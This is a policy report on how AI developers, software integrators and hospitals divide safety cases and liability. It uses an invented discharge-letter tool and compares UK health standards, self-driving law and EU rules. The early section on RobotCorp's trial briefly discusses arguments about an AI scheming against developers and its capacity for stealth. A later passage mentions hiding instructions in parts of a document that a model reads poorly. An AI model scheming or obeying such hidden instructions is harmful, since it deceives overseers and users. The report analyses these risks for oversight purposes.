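The RobotCorp team listed 18 defeaters against its own draft safety case, 11 of which concerned the inability argument it had borrowed. One was that nobody had defined "basic situational awareness" precisely enough to say what would disprove the claim. The team also looked for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications not literally true but accurate enough for the decision. It tested four candidates from the borrowed argument, including the assumption that an AI's stealth resembles a human's, and accepted none.

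These results are better evidence of what customers lack than of how well Google DeepMind argues. Google DeepMind had not offered its case as a component, and the reviewers could not tell whether it had used the case to decide on a release or only as research. They called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications and praised the decision to open-source the tests. The review and the trial are not independent of each other, because Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield took part in both.

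### From a deployment to an investment review

The team first had to decide whether RobotCorp could use Gemini 2.5 for general purposes. It found defeaters it could not resolve, so it narrowed the scope to a coding agent for product developers. It also expanded the system it was assessing to include the robots and the company's software development process. Physical limits on a robot could then protect people even if faulty code got through.

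This made a safety case conceivable, but most of the evidence for the new safeguards did not exist. The team therefore postponed any decision to deploy the agent. The head of product development would first decide, at a project review, whether to keep investing in safeguards and evidence. This smaller decision was much easier to justify because it exposed nobody to the agent's code and the company could reverse it.

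The draft safety case still had a demanding top claim. The probability of unacceptable harm over three months had to be below 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable meant a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team divided this allowance among three sources of harm:

1/20,000 (human malice) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming) = 1/10,000

RobotCorp's safety case works out only part of the scheming branch in depth and leaves malice and mistakes to separate safety cases outside the project. Most of the known risk from the discharge tool comes from mistakes, so a hospital that copied RobotCorp's approach would have to develop that branch itself.

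Barrett and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They did not derive the figure of 1 in 10,000 from anything. They also did not compare the cost of the safeguards with the expected gain in productivity, a comparison the head of product development would need for an investment decision. They plan to delete the borrowed inability argument from any future version, so the customer's case would contain almost nothing from the published one.

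The trial was mainly meant to test a way of showing that decision-makers understand the safety case they rely on. The decision-maker writes a statement that separates what they can explain themselves from what they take on trust, and records whether the decision depends on anything they don't understand. The team designed tests of this understanding, such as planting an error in the safety case to see if the decision-maker finds it, but did not run them. The idea would suit a hospital, where the safety officer does not need to understand how the laboratory trained the model but does need to know that the omission rate depends on which pages of the record the firm sends.

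### What a model could come with

Barrett and colleagues think an inability case that makes no assumptions about oversight would be a very useful component safety case for customers. But such a case will probably become impossible to make for the most capable models as their abilities grow. An alignment case would serve customers equally well, but Barrett and colleagues know of none. Customers therefore have to design their own safeguards and prove that these work, which was hard even on paper in the trial.

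Their more modest requests, which the last section described, would help straight away. For the discharge tool, they might look like this:

- Assumptions of use, with the customer's duties: "These results apply to English text of up to 30,000 words. The integrator must check that the text contains the full medication history."
- Failure modes with rates: "In summaries of long documents, the model omitted a stated change in 4 of 10,000 cases. Most omissions concerned the middle of the document."
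- Capability results tied to one configuration: "We measured these figures on version 3.2 with the standard instructions. They do not apply to version 3.3."

The figures are invented, but a laboratory could produce real ones with ordinary testing. Counting omissions in 10,000 summaries is much easier than showing that a model is incapable of deceiving its developer, so the information the software firm lacks is among the easiest for a laboratory to supply. The firm would still have to repeat part of the test on patient records, because the laboratory's documents might be tidier than a ward's.

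RobotCorp could limit a robot's movements in hardware, regardless of its code. The hospital has nothing comparable to stop a wrong letter from reaching a family doctor, so it depends more on good information about the model.

### Why developers hold back

Developers have reasonable grounds for publishing less than customers would like. Test methods and training details are commercially valuable, and competitors also read system cards. Google's framework provides for sharing information with governments subject to confidentiality and security, even when Google finds that a model poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets. A developer can still publish an error rate, since a customer can use it without knowing how the developer trained the model.

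Publishing weaknesses can also help people who want to exploit them. This is a strong argument for withholding ways to defeat a safeguard against weapons development, but a much weaker one for withholding the failures in the hospital example. Learning that a model overlooks details in the middle of long documents helps a hospital a great deal and an attacker only a little. Some weaknesses fall in between. For example, someone could hide an instruction in the part of a document that the model or its checker reads badly. A developer could describe these weaknesses to registered customers instead of the public.

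The hardest objection to answer is that any list of failure modes would be incomplete, because a general-purpose model has unlimited uses. Customers might also treat the list as complete and stop looking for hazards of their own. However, many uses share a few basic tasks, such as summarising a long document, copying figures or following a list of instructions. A laboratory could measure the model's performance on each task under stated conditions, and the integrator could work out which tasks matter for its own use. This would give the integrator a starting point, though it would not cover every use.

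Publishing a safety case can also put a developer at a disadvantage. Google DeepMind published an argument and received a detailed critique, while companies that published nothing comparable did not. The reviewers acknowledge that their criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases, so they tried to keep it constructive. A developer's lawyers might also warn that a published error rate could be used as evidence in court.

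### Checks by people outside the company

If customers cannot see the evidence, someone they trust could examine it for them. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case suggest that a developer should say when it is withholding evidence, explain what part that evidence plays in the argument, and where possible show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. Customers would then at least know that someone independent had examined the withheld evidence.

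METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also elects much of the company's board, has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes. This gives the company's management less control over who examines its work, though the trust is part of Anthropic's governance. At Google, internal bodies make the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of Google's framework, welcomes several of the changes but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

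In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged OpenAI's oversight committees, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to protect work with independent experts and give employees clear procedures for it. OpenAI had dismissed all three the week before, and accounts of the reasons differ, so they are not neutral. They know the subject, though, since Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. In September, Wallstreetcn had carried a report that OpenAI would let third parties assess models during training and development.

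Governments with enough staff could check more than private reviewers can. In 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the European safety chapter backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, although they expected the rules to cover only 5 to 15 developers. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues want California to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Neither proposal would require officials to count omissions in discharge letters.

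Customers could jointly fund that kind of check. The review of Google DeepMind's case took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly 78 working days. No single hospital would put that much work into reviewing a laboratory's evidence about one model. Split among the 100 hospitals that use the discharge tool, it would be less than a day each. The laboratory would have to give the reviewers access, and it would be more likely to do so for 100 hospitals than for one.

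## How do health care and self-driving divide the argument between maker and operator?

English health standards call for a safety case from the company that makes a product like the discharge tool and another from each organisation that uses it. Parliament has also divided the work between the maker of a self-driving vehicle and its operator, but in a different way. Both regimes cover products with one known purpose, which makes the division easier than it would be for a general-purpose model.

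### One case from the maker and one from each hospital

The standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to find and control the risks that their products pose to patients. DCB0160 requires the hospitals, family doctors' practices and care providers that use the software to do the same for their own wards, staff and computer systems. Both standards date from 2009, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

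*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, while every customer needs its own. The discharge tool would therefore need 101 safety cases, one from the software firm and one from each of the 100 hospitals. The laboratory would probably write none, because DCB0129 covers makers of health IT systems and a general-purpose model isn't a health IT system. The firm would have to argue that the model is safe, as well as its own software, using whatever the laboratory chose to publish.

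Each side keeps a hazard log, a running list of each hazard's causes, the harm it could do, the measures that control it and the remaining risk. The clinical safety case report sets out the argument and summarises the evidence. On each side, a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety, is responsible for the assessment. Oskrochi and colleagues write that these officers often have to challenge senior managers during a purchase or under a development deadline. Their training typically lasts nine to twelve hours, much of it online.

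The firm must tell each hospital which safety measures it leaves to hospital staff, known as transferred controls, and the hospital must assess them and put them in place. The hospital also has a right to the firm's safety case report, according to *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026). Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, makers must disclose the residual risks, for example in the manual, but may keep their analysis to themselves. An English hospital can therefore ask for more from the maker of a records system than the customers of an AI laboratory usually get.

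### A stopped blood thinner in both hazard logs

The entries below are invented. NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs for AI note-taking tools in 2026 and 2027, according to its page *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*.

| | Software firm's log (DCB0129) | One hospital's log (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A signed summary omits that the hospital stopped a blood thinner | The same |
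| Causes | The software does not send the history page, or the model overlooks the change | Two wards record stopped medicines only in free-text notes |
| Possible harm | The family doctor renews the drug and the patient bleeds | The same |
| Own control | A program compares each draft with the record system's list of stopped medicines | A pharmacist checks the letters of patients who take blood thinners |
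| Transferred control | The doctor compares every draft with the full record | Not feasible on current staffing, so the pharmacist's check replaces it |

The firm transferred its control to the hospital in one sentence, but the hospital has to find the staff to carry it out. If a full comparison takes five minutes, 20,000 drafts take about 1,670 hours a year, roughly one doctor's working year. The pharmacist's check takes only 100 hours if 1,200 of the patients take blood thinners.

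But the two controls have different effects. Suppose the tool omits 20 medication changes a year at this hospital, two of them involving blood thinners. The firm's control, at a 90% catch rate, would miss two omissions a year, including a blood thinner about once every five years. The pharmacist might catch nearly every blood thinner, but doctors who skim the other drafts might catch only 80% of the remaining 18 omissions. The hospital would then send out between three and four faulty letters a year instead of two. It could reasonably prefer this, because a missing blood thinner is more dangerous than most other omissions, but in its safety case it has to give this reason and accept the extra letters as a residual risk.

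The firm also needs to know about the change. Its log, which it uses for all 100 hospitals, still lists a doctor who reads the full record. If the firm later removed its comparison program to make the tool faster, it might cite the doctors' check as the remaining safeguard, even though that check no longer exists at this hospital.

### How many products have both safety cases?

Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. The replies covered 14,747 deployments of digital products, counting a product once for each organisation that used it, although only about 9,000 came with usable data on safety cases. Both safety cases existed for 17.3% of these deployments. A further 8.7% had only the manufacturer's and 4.6% had only the operator's. The remaining 70.1% had neither. (The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because the organisations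 didn't all answer every question.)

Even among the products with some safety case, roughly four in ten had only half of the argument. The organisations in the 4.6% group assessed their own use of a product without a record of the maker's analysis, so they could not have known which controls the maker had transferred to them.

Some of the missing documents may exist in a supplier's files. One organisation said it kept no record of the manufacturer's safety case and didn't request it when buying software, since suppliers "should provide this by default". Others reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or at the next upgrade. The researchers did not assess the quality of the safety cases that did exist, but they know of some that were lightly edited templates or copied whole from another organisation. Nobody monitors compliance centrally. The figures therefore don't measure how dangerous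 the products are, but they do show that often neither of the two required safety cases was produced.

Waiting for a serious incident is a poor policy for diffuse failures. Oskrochi and colleagues cite a fault in QRISK2, a calculator that family doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke. From 2009 to 2016, one supplier's version misread some of the codes in patients' records and produced wrong scores that looked like ordinary ones. The fault affected at least 260,000 people.

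A follow-up study in *BMJ Innovations* investigated the reasons for the low compliance. It calls for a central body to assess products while hospitals manage local risks, a more professional workforce of safety officers, and stronger enforcement, according to BMJ Group (2026). Central assessment would suit the discharge tool, because one team could examine the firm's safety case properly instead of 100 hospitals each glancing at it. Each hospital would still have to find out whether its own doctors read the drafts.

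### AI note-taking tools

Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes or a letter, are the closest real products to the discharge tool. NHS England has told hospitals to adopt them "at pace". A study it sponsored found that clinicians using them spent 23.5% more of their appointments interacting directly with patients.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists missing information and over-reliance among the risks. It tells hospitals to obtain the supplier's safety case report, write their own, and ask for evidence on the rate of errors and omissions. Users must review and approve every output. Hospitals should also audit the notes and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. This would help with the discharge tool, whose maker sees only the errors that doctors correct.

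The guidance leaves most of the checking to individual hospitals. NHS England keeps a national registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found errors in both drug names and diagnoses. Twenty-seven AI scribes were in use, and none came under medical device regulation.

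Device status matters because the manufacturer of a medical device must monitor its performance after the sale and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. According to SSLMCs, a group of committees that represent family doctors, NHS England said in June 2025 that any scribe that summarises consultations needed at least the lowest class of device status. NHS England's current guidance makes device status depend on the purpose that the manufacturer states, so a supplier that describes its product as purely administrative may avoid the monitoring and reporting duties, although DCB0129 still applies.

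Tim Cooper, the clinical safety officer at the scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. He is probably right that many need it. But training is another transferred control, which Heidi's customers would largely have to carry out, and it doesn't give a ward doctor more time. Even a well-trained doctor who can't see the history page has nothing to compare the draft with.

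### The national review

NHS England held 11 focus groups on the two standards between January and July 2025, with manufacturers, care organisations, safety officers and other experts. Every group wanted to keep the requirements mandatory but found gaps in them. The standards lacked adequate rules for governing AI, for complex interactions between systems and for cooperation between organisations. Participants also wanted better monitoring after a product goes into use, and stricter requirements for riskier products. They found no existing standard that could replace these two.

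NHS England then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026 and promised a report on the responses that would propose how to revise the standards.

A revision of the standards could have more legal force. The present versions carry only a duty to "have regard to" them, which allows departures for a good reason, although Oskrochi and colleagues call them legal requirements. Since July 2025, NHS England has been able to impose a stronger duty, "must comply", for new standards, and since February 2026 the law has allowed such a duty to cover IT suppliers too. Stronger powers would matter most for the buyers who never asked for a safety case. They would not alone fill the gap on AI, because a firm can comply fully with DCB0129 and still know very little about the model inside its product.

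### Who answers for a self-driving vehicle?

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two roles. An authorised self-driving entity, which might be a carmaker or a software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives. Some vehicles will carry a "user-in-charge", a person who can take over the driving. When a vehicle has no user-in-charge, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator oversees the journey and has general responsibility for problems along the way, such as the car stopping in a dangerous place. One company can hold both roles.

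*Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation by the Department for Transport, sets out the "self-driving test" that the entity's vehicle has to pass. The vehicle must have a feature that is designed to drive autonomously and can do so safely and legally. The vehicle also needs type approval, a technical check against common standards. Under a planned United Nations regulation, that check would include a safety case and an assessment of how the manufacturer manages safety. The operator has to meet licensing rules, which the government is developing separately.

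In June 2025 the department said it planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The UN regulation would take effect in early 2027 if the countries involved adopt it.

To judge whether a vehicle passes the test, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The draft of June 2026 contains ten, under which a self-driving vehicle should:

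1. Obey traffic laws and the Highway Code.
2. Stay under control at all times.
3. Anticipate hazards and respond to them.
4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably.
6. Improve road safety for everyone, without shifting a disproportionate risk onto any group.
7. Deal safely with other road users, above all the most vulnerable.
8. Deal safely with the emergency services.
9. Drive itself only within the limits of its design.
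10. Suit the territory where it will operate.

The minimum standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for a machine, while industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured.

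The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. For some time, British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, police records are unreliable in some areas, and collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The government would instead test how vehicles behave before release and measure outcomes every year afterwards. For the discharge tool, that would mean checking before release that drafts list every stopped medicine, and counting harmed patients afterwards.

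The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as such drivers. This doesn't quite follow, because a fault in shared software affects every car in the fleet, while a careful driver's blind spot endangers only the people near one car. The annual monitoring therefore has to catch faults that a behavioural test on a few vehicles might miss.

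### What the maker may leave to the operator

The most important difference between the two regimes is whether the maker's argument can rely on a person to catch the system's errors. The discharge tool's maker can assume that a doctor will catch most of them. A self-driving vehicle has to drive safely without human monitoring, so its maker can't assume that anyone is watching the road. The operator deals with breakdowns and other problems, but the maker can't treat the driving itself as a control transferred to the operator.

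If the same rule applied to the discharge tool, the firm would have to meet the safety target without counting on the doctors. Doctors catch nine omissions in ten on the earlier figures, so the tool would have to become ten times more reliable. That might delay a useful product for years, so the rule isn't obviously right for hospitals. But it would stop the two sides from each relying on the other.

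The self-driving rule has an exception. Vehicles with a user-in-charge will sometimes hand control back to that person, and the maker will then again depend on a human who has had little to do and may be reading or half asleep. The draft principles don't cover this handover, which the department leaves to other parts of the framework.

| | Discharge tool under DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Robotaxi under the 2024 Act |
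|---|---|---|
| Who sees incidents | Each hospital sees its own, if anyone notices them | The operator and the entity, and the government can require their data |
| Who can stop the system | Each hospital for itself, the firm for all its customers | The operator for its own vehicles, the government for every vehicle under an authorisation |
| If the maker's case is weak | The hospital may buy the product anyway | The government can refuse or withdraw authorisation |
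| If the operator's case is weak | Doctors may not carry out the checks that the firm relied on | Problems on a journey may last longer, but the car must still drive safely |

The right-hand column describes powers that the government has barely used, because no self-driving vehicles operate at scale in Great Britain. The left-hand column describes standards in place since 2009 and the shortcuts that busy organisations take in applying them. Self-driving regulation may also look less tidy after a few years of practice.

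Even so, the self-driving regime collects information better. A collision usually leaves damage, a location and data from the vehicle. The government must also publish a yearly assessment of how self-driving vehicles perform, and a fleet's combined figures can reveal patterns that a single journey would not. *Automated vehicles* cites research by the American company Waymo, which compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving and found that the driverless vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Nobody could make a similar comparison for the discharge tool, because the 100 hospitals don't pool their records of errors.

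In health care, a hospital can protect itself against a maker's weak safety case by refusing to buy. The NHS tells care organisations, in its guidance for adopters, not to adopt technology that fails the standards. But a single hospital has little influence over a supplier with 99 other customers, and the compliance figures suggest that many hospitals don't ask for the safety case. By contrast, if the transport secretary refuses to authorise a self-driving vehicle, it can't drive itself on any British road.

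### Products with a fixed purpose

Because a self-driving car has the fixed purpose of driving, its maker has a list of hazards, a human standard to compare it with and a set of behaviours to test. An authorisation can also restrict the places and conditions in which the car drives itself. The laboratory's model has none of these, because it has no single use. The standard "as safe as a careful and competent human" means little unless the human's task is specified.

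The software firm can supply the missing purpose when it builds the discharge tool, but users may not keep to it. NHS England warns that products built on language models may gain new functions unintentionally, and that a user's instructions can take a product beyond its intended purpose. A doctor might type "and suggest a dose for the new tablet" into the box for comments on the draft. If the tool answered, it would be giving treatment advice, and neither the firm nor the hospital would have written a safety case for that. NHS England expects suppliers of scribes to add safeguards against this. A car's limits are easier to enforce because a passenger can't make it do a different job by rewording a request.

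A fixed purpose also makes it easier to name one organisation that is responsible for the whole product. If a self-driving entity buys its vision model from another company, the entity still has to show that the vehicle drives safely. Some respondents wanted the safety principles to also cover the supply chain, but the department kept them focused on the vehicle. Similarly, DCB0129 makes the software firm responsible for a product whose most important part it didn't build. A carmaker can test a model it has bought on the roads where its cars will drive. The software firm can test its tool on real patient records only if hospitals allow it, and it has to repeat the tests whenever the laboratory replaces the model.

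## Who answers for harm that cannot be traced?

The rules for health care and self-driving vehicles specify which organisations must argue that a product is safe. They give less guidance on who answers to a patient who bleeds because a letter didn't mention that their blood thinner had been stopped. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers would all ask who was "responsible", but they would often mean different things by the word.

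### Four senses of responsibility

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, distinguish four senses of the word, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- Role responsibility is the set of tasks and duties that come with a position. A ward doctor has to check the draft.
- Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, as a model does when it overlooks a line in the record.
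- Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for the outcome.
- Legal responsibility, or liability, means having to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment.

Causation, moral responsibility and legal liability for a harm can fall on different parties. In 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and lost the predicted path each time, so its warning came too late. The safety driver was distracted, and Uber had done little to monitor drivers' attention. The software was a cause of the death but can't bear moral or legal responsibility. Prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim out of court. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

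The case illustrates two problems. A responsibility gap exists when an AI system contributes to harm but its makers are hard to hold responsible, because they could not fully predict its behaviour or the conditions it would meet. A "liability sink" is a person who takes the blame for output they did not create and may not understand. The doctor who signs a discharge letter could easily become one.

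Some philosophers think responsibility gaps have the advantage of sparing individuals unfair blame. Ryan and colleagues disagree, because an organisation that never establishes who did what can't learn from its mistakes. A later paper by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, bases moral responsibility on answerability instead of blame. People are answerable if others can reasonably ask them to justify what they did, and a good justification may clear them. Answerability suits diffuse failures, because most of the people involved will have acted reasonably.

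### Mapping the duties around a diabetes tool

Ryan and colleagues also propose drawing responsibilities as a diagram. Every entry has the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", with a label showing which sense of "responsible" is meant. An actor is a person, an institution or an AI system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The diagram also contains resources, such as a dataset or a prediction, and arrows that show who uses them and who is subordinate to whom.

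The analysts draw a diagram of the duties as planned. They then test each duty with guidewords such as "missing", "misassigned", "overloaded", "duplicated" and "late", as in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). When they redraw the diagram to include the failures, some role responsibilities become causal, moral or legal responsibilities, though an AI system's responsibility can only become causal.

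Their example is a tool they are developing. It predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a related illness, or of an event such as a heart attack, in the next six months. A clinician uses it as a second opinion. The 2024 analysis found two tasks with no owner: establishing good practice for developing medical AI, and checking the software tools used to build the predictor. The clinician had too many tasks, and was compensating for errors that several other people had introduced. Wherever a prediction might be wrong, the remedy was for the clinician to talk to the patient, study the tool's explanation and use professional judgement.

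The later paper examines the training data. Clinics had kept the records to treat patients, so nobody was responsible for gathering data to train an AI. There were about 20 times as many records from less deprived patients as from more deprived ones, and the more deprived patients' records had more gaps. A clinician who failed to record one test made little difference to the whole dataset. Ryan and colleagues compare this to the philosophical problem of "insignificant hands". They add the task of compensating for the bias and assign it to the AI developer, who had the skills to do it.

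The developer received this task although it had not caused the gaps. That is a useful precedent for diffuse failures, where a search for the person at fault may fail. There is still little evidence for the method. Its inventors analysed their own tool, have only informal feedback from experts, and have not tried the method on a real safety case. They also exclude general-purpose models from its scope.

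### Contribution, knowledge, control and prevention

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examine rules on online platforms, personal data and finance. They find that regulators mostly hold the organisation that uses an AI responsible, even for risks that its suppliers created. They suggest keeping that organisation primarily responsible, but also holding each supplier accountable according to how far it contributed to the risk, knew about it, controlled it and could prevent it.

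For the missing blood thinner, the answer depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Main contribution | Knowledge | Control | Easiest prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software never sent the history page | Firm | Firm and hospital each know half | Firm | Firm changes the software once for all hospitals |
| The model overlooked a line in a long record | Laboratory | Laboratory, if it tested long texts | Laboratory, and partly the firm | Firm adds a check or sends shorter texts |
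| The doctor signed after 30 seconds | Doctor and hospital managers | Doctor and managers | Managers | Managers provide time or a narrower check |

If the software never sent the page, nearly every criterion points to the firm. If the model overlooked a line, the laboratory contributed most to the harm, but the firm could most easily have prevented it. Reed and colleagues don't rank the four criteria, so two regulators could apply them to the same letter and reach different conclusions. If the doctor signed the letter in a hurry, the case is easier to judge because the managers decided how much time the doctor had, even though the doctor's name is on the letter.

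Assigning responsibility according to what an organisation knew can penalise the one that looks for problems. A firm that audits signed letters will learn about omissions and have to answer for them, while a firm that never looks can plead ignorance. Reed and colleagues observe that current rules already create this incentive not to look. The criterion would therefore have to include what an organisation could have found out with reasonable effort.

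The principle may also help the hospital less than it seems. Reed and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that acts without human approval. When a person approves the output, Reed and colleagues think the organisation using the AI remains responsible and should use training and procedures to prevent rubber-stamping. Most of the responsibility for the discharge tool would then remain with hospitals that can't examine the model. Microsoft, a major AI supplier, funded the research. Suppliers benefit from keeping customers primarily responsible, though the paper also proposes regulating suppliers directly, which is not in their interest.

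### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act already gives each organisation in the chain some duties. If the 100 hospitals were in the European Union, the laboratory would be the provider of a general-purpose model, the software firm the provider of an AI system, and each hospital a deployer. The documentation that the laboratory must give the firm is generic, as Reed and colleagues point out, so it need not cover the risks of a particular customer's product.

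The Act attaches its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system has to manage its risks, show before sale that it meets the Act's requirements, and monitor it afterwards. Under Article 26, the deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, ensure that the input data are suitable, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend use if it has reason to suspect a risk. Reed and colleagues note that most of these are duties of care. A hospital must have a monitoring system, but it does not guarantee that no patient will come to harm. The duty to suspend use is absolute, but it does not apply to a hospital that unknowingly sends two faulty letters a year, because the hospital has no reason to suspect a risk.

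The discharge tool would probably be high-risk only if it were a medical device that needed an outside assessment. A firm that successfully presented it as an administrative aid could avoid these duties.

An organisation can also take on the provider's duties for a system that someone else built. Under Article 25, this happens if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market (a contract may divide the duties differently);
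- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital that began using the discharge tool to recommend doses might therefore become a provider. The software firm would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate and supply the necessary information unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. This would give the software firm a legal basis for requesting error rates from the laboratory, though not a right to any particular figure.

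The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The 2026 amendment moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If the discharge tool were a medical device, the firm and the hospitals would have until August 2028 to comply. The duties for general-purpose models already apply.

### The new Product Liability Directive

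The AI Act regulates companies but doesn't give a harmed patient a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. Ryan and colleagues cite legal research suggesting that the withdrawn proposal would not have solved the problem of identifying who caused the harm.

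Patients will instead have to rely on national contract and negligence law and on the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) The 1985 directive still covers older products. Under either directive, a patient has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

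The European Union's new directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), explicitly makes software a product. Its preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers and includes software used over the internet, but it excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The firm's lawyers could argue that a discharge letter is information and that the patient's complaint concerns only its content. The patient could reply that the product is the software that wrote the letter, and that this software is unsafe because it omits medicines. The patient seems to have the better argument, since otherwise few tools that produce text could be defective, but a court would have to settle it.

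If the tool is a defective product, the firm is liable for all of it, including a defective model inside it. The laboratory is also liable if its model made the tool defective, and the patient can then claim the full amount from either company. The laboratory can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the firm's design, such as the decision to send only three days of notes. The doctor's failure to notice the omission doesn't reduce what the firm owes the patient. The firm may therefore have to pay in full when the doctor's check fails, even if its safety case relies on that check.

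The hospital isn't normally liable under the directive, because it isn't the manufacturer. That changes if it substantially modifies the tool without the firm's consent and then puts it into use. A patient can still sue the hospital for negligence under national law.

Several provisions help claimants to prove their case:

- A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
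- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

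The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

### Late laws and missing kinds of damage

Governments have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and many are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an alert from the law firm Reed Smith, reported less than four months before the deadline that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament. Nicolas (2026), writing for German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the new rules will cover apps, other software and AI from 9 December. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

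The delay matters because a patient normally can't use a directive directly against a private company, so in a country without a new law they would have to rely on the old one. National versions may also differ. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to trigger there.

The directive compensates people for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also compensates them for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for damage to data that they never use for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't create liability under it by themselves. The directive therefore covers a patient who bleeds, including the income they lose as a result. It doesn't cover a hospital that spends 500 hours rechecking old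 letters, or a patient whose letter was wrong but whose family doctor happened to notice in time, although the tool exposed that patient to the same risk.

### Would the presumptions reach a diffuse failure?

A patient who obtained the hospital record, the draft and the signed letter might have a strong case. The documents would show that the tool left out the blood thinner, and the presumptions are meant for complexity like that of a language model.

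Most patients would never get that far. Bleeding is a known risk of blood thinners, so a patient has little reason to suspect the letter, and may not know that software drafted it. A court can't order disclosure until somebody brings a claim. The three-year limit for bringing one starts only when the patient knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. But the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. The directive extends this to 25 years for latent injuries, which take a long time to appear. That probably wouldn't help here, because the bleeding appears quickly and only its cause stays hidden.

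A claimant has to show that the tool is defective, and one omission may not be enough. If doctors who write letters by hand leave out more medicines than the tool does, the tool may be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The claimant may then need statistics, which European judges have accepted before. Chambers, a legal publisher, describes a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by Boston Scientific. The Court of Justice held that if a group of devices failed significantly more often than normal, every device in the group could count as defective without proof of an individual fault. In a 2017 case about a vaccine, the court let national judges infer both defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

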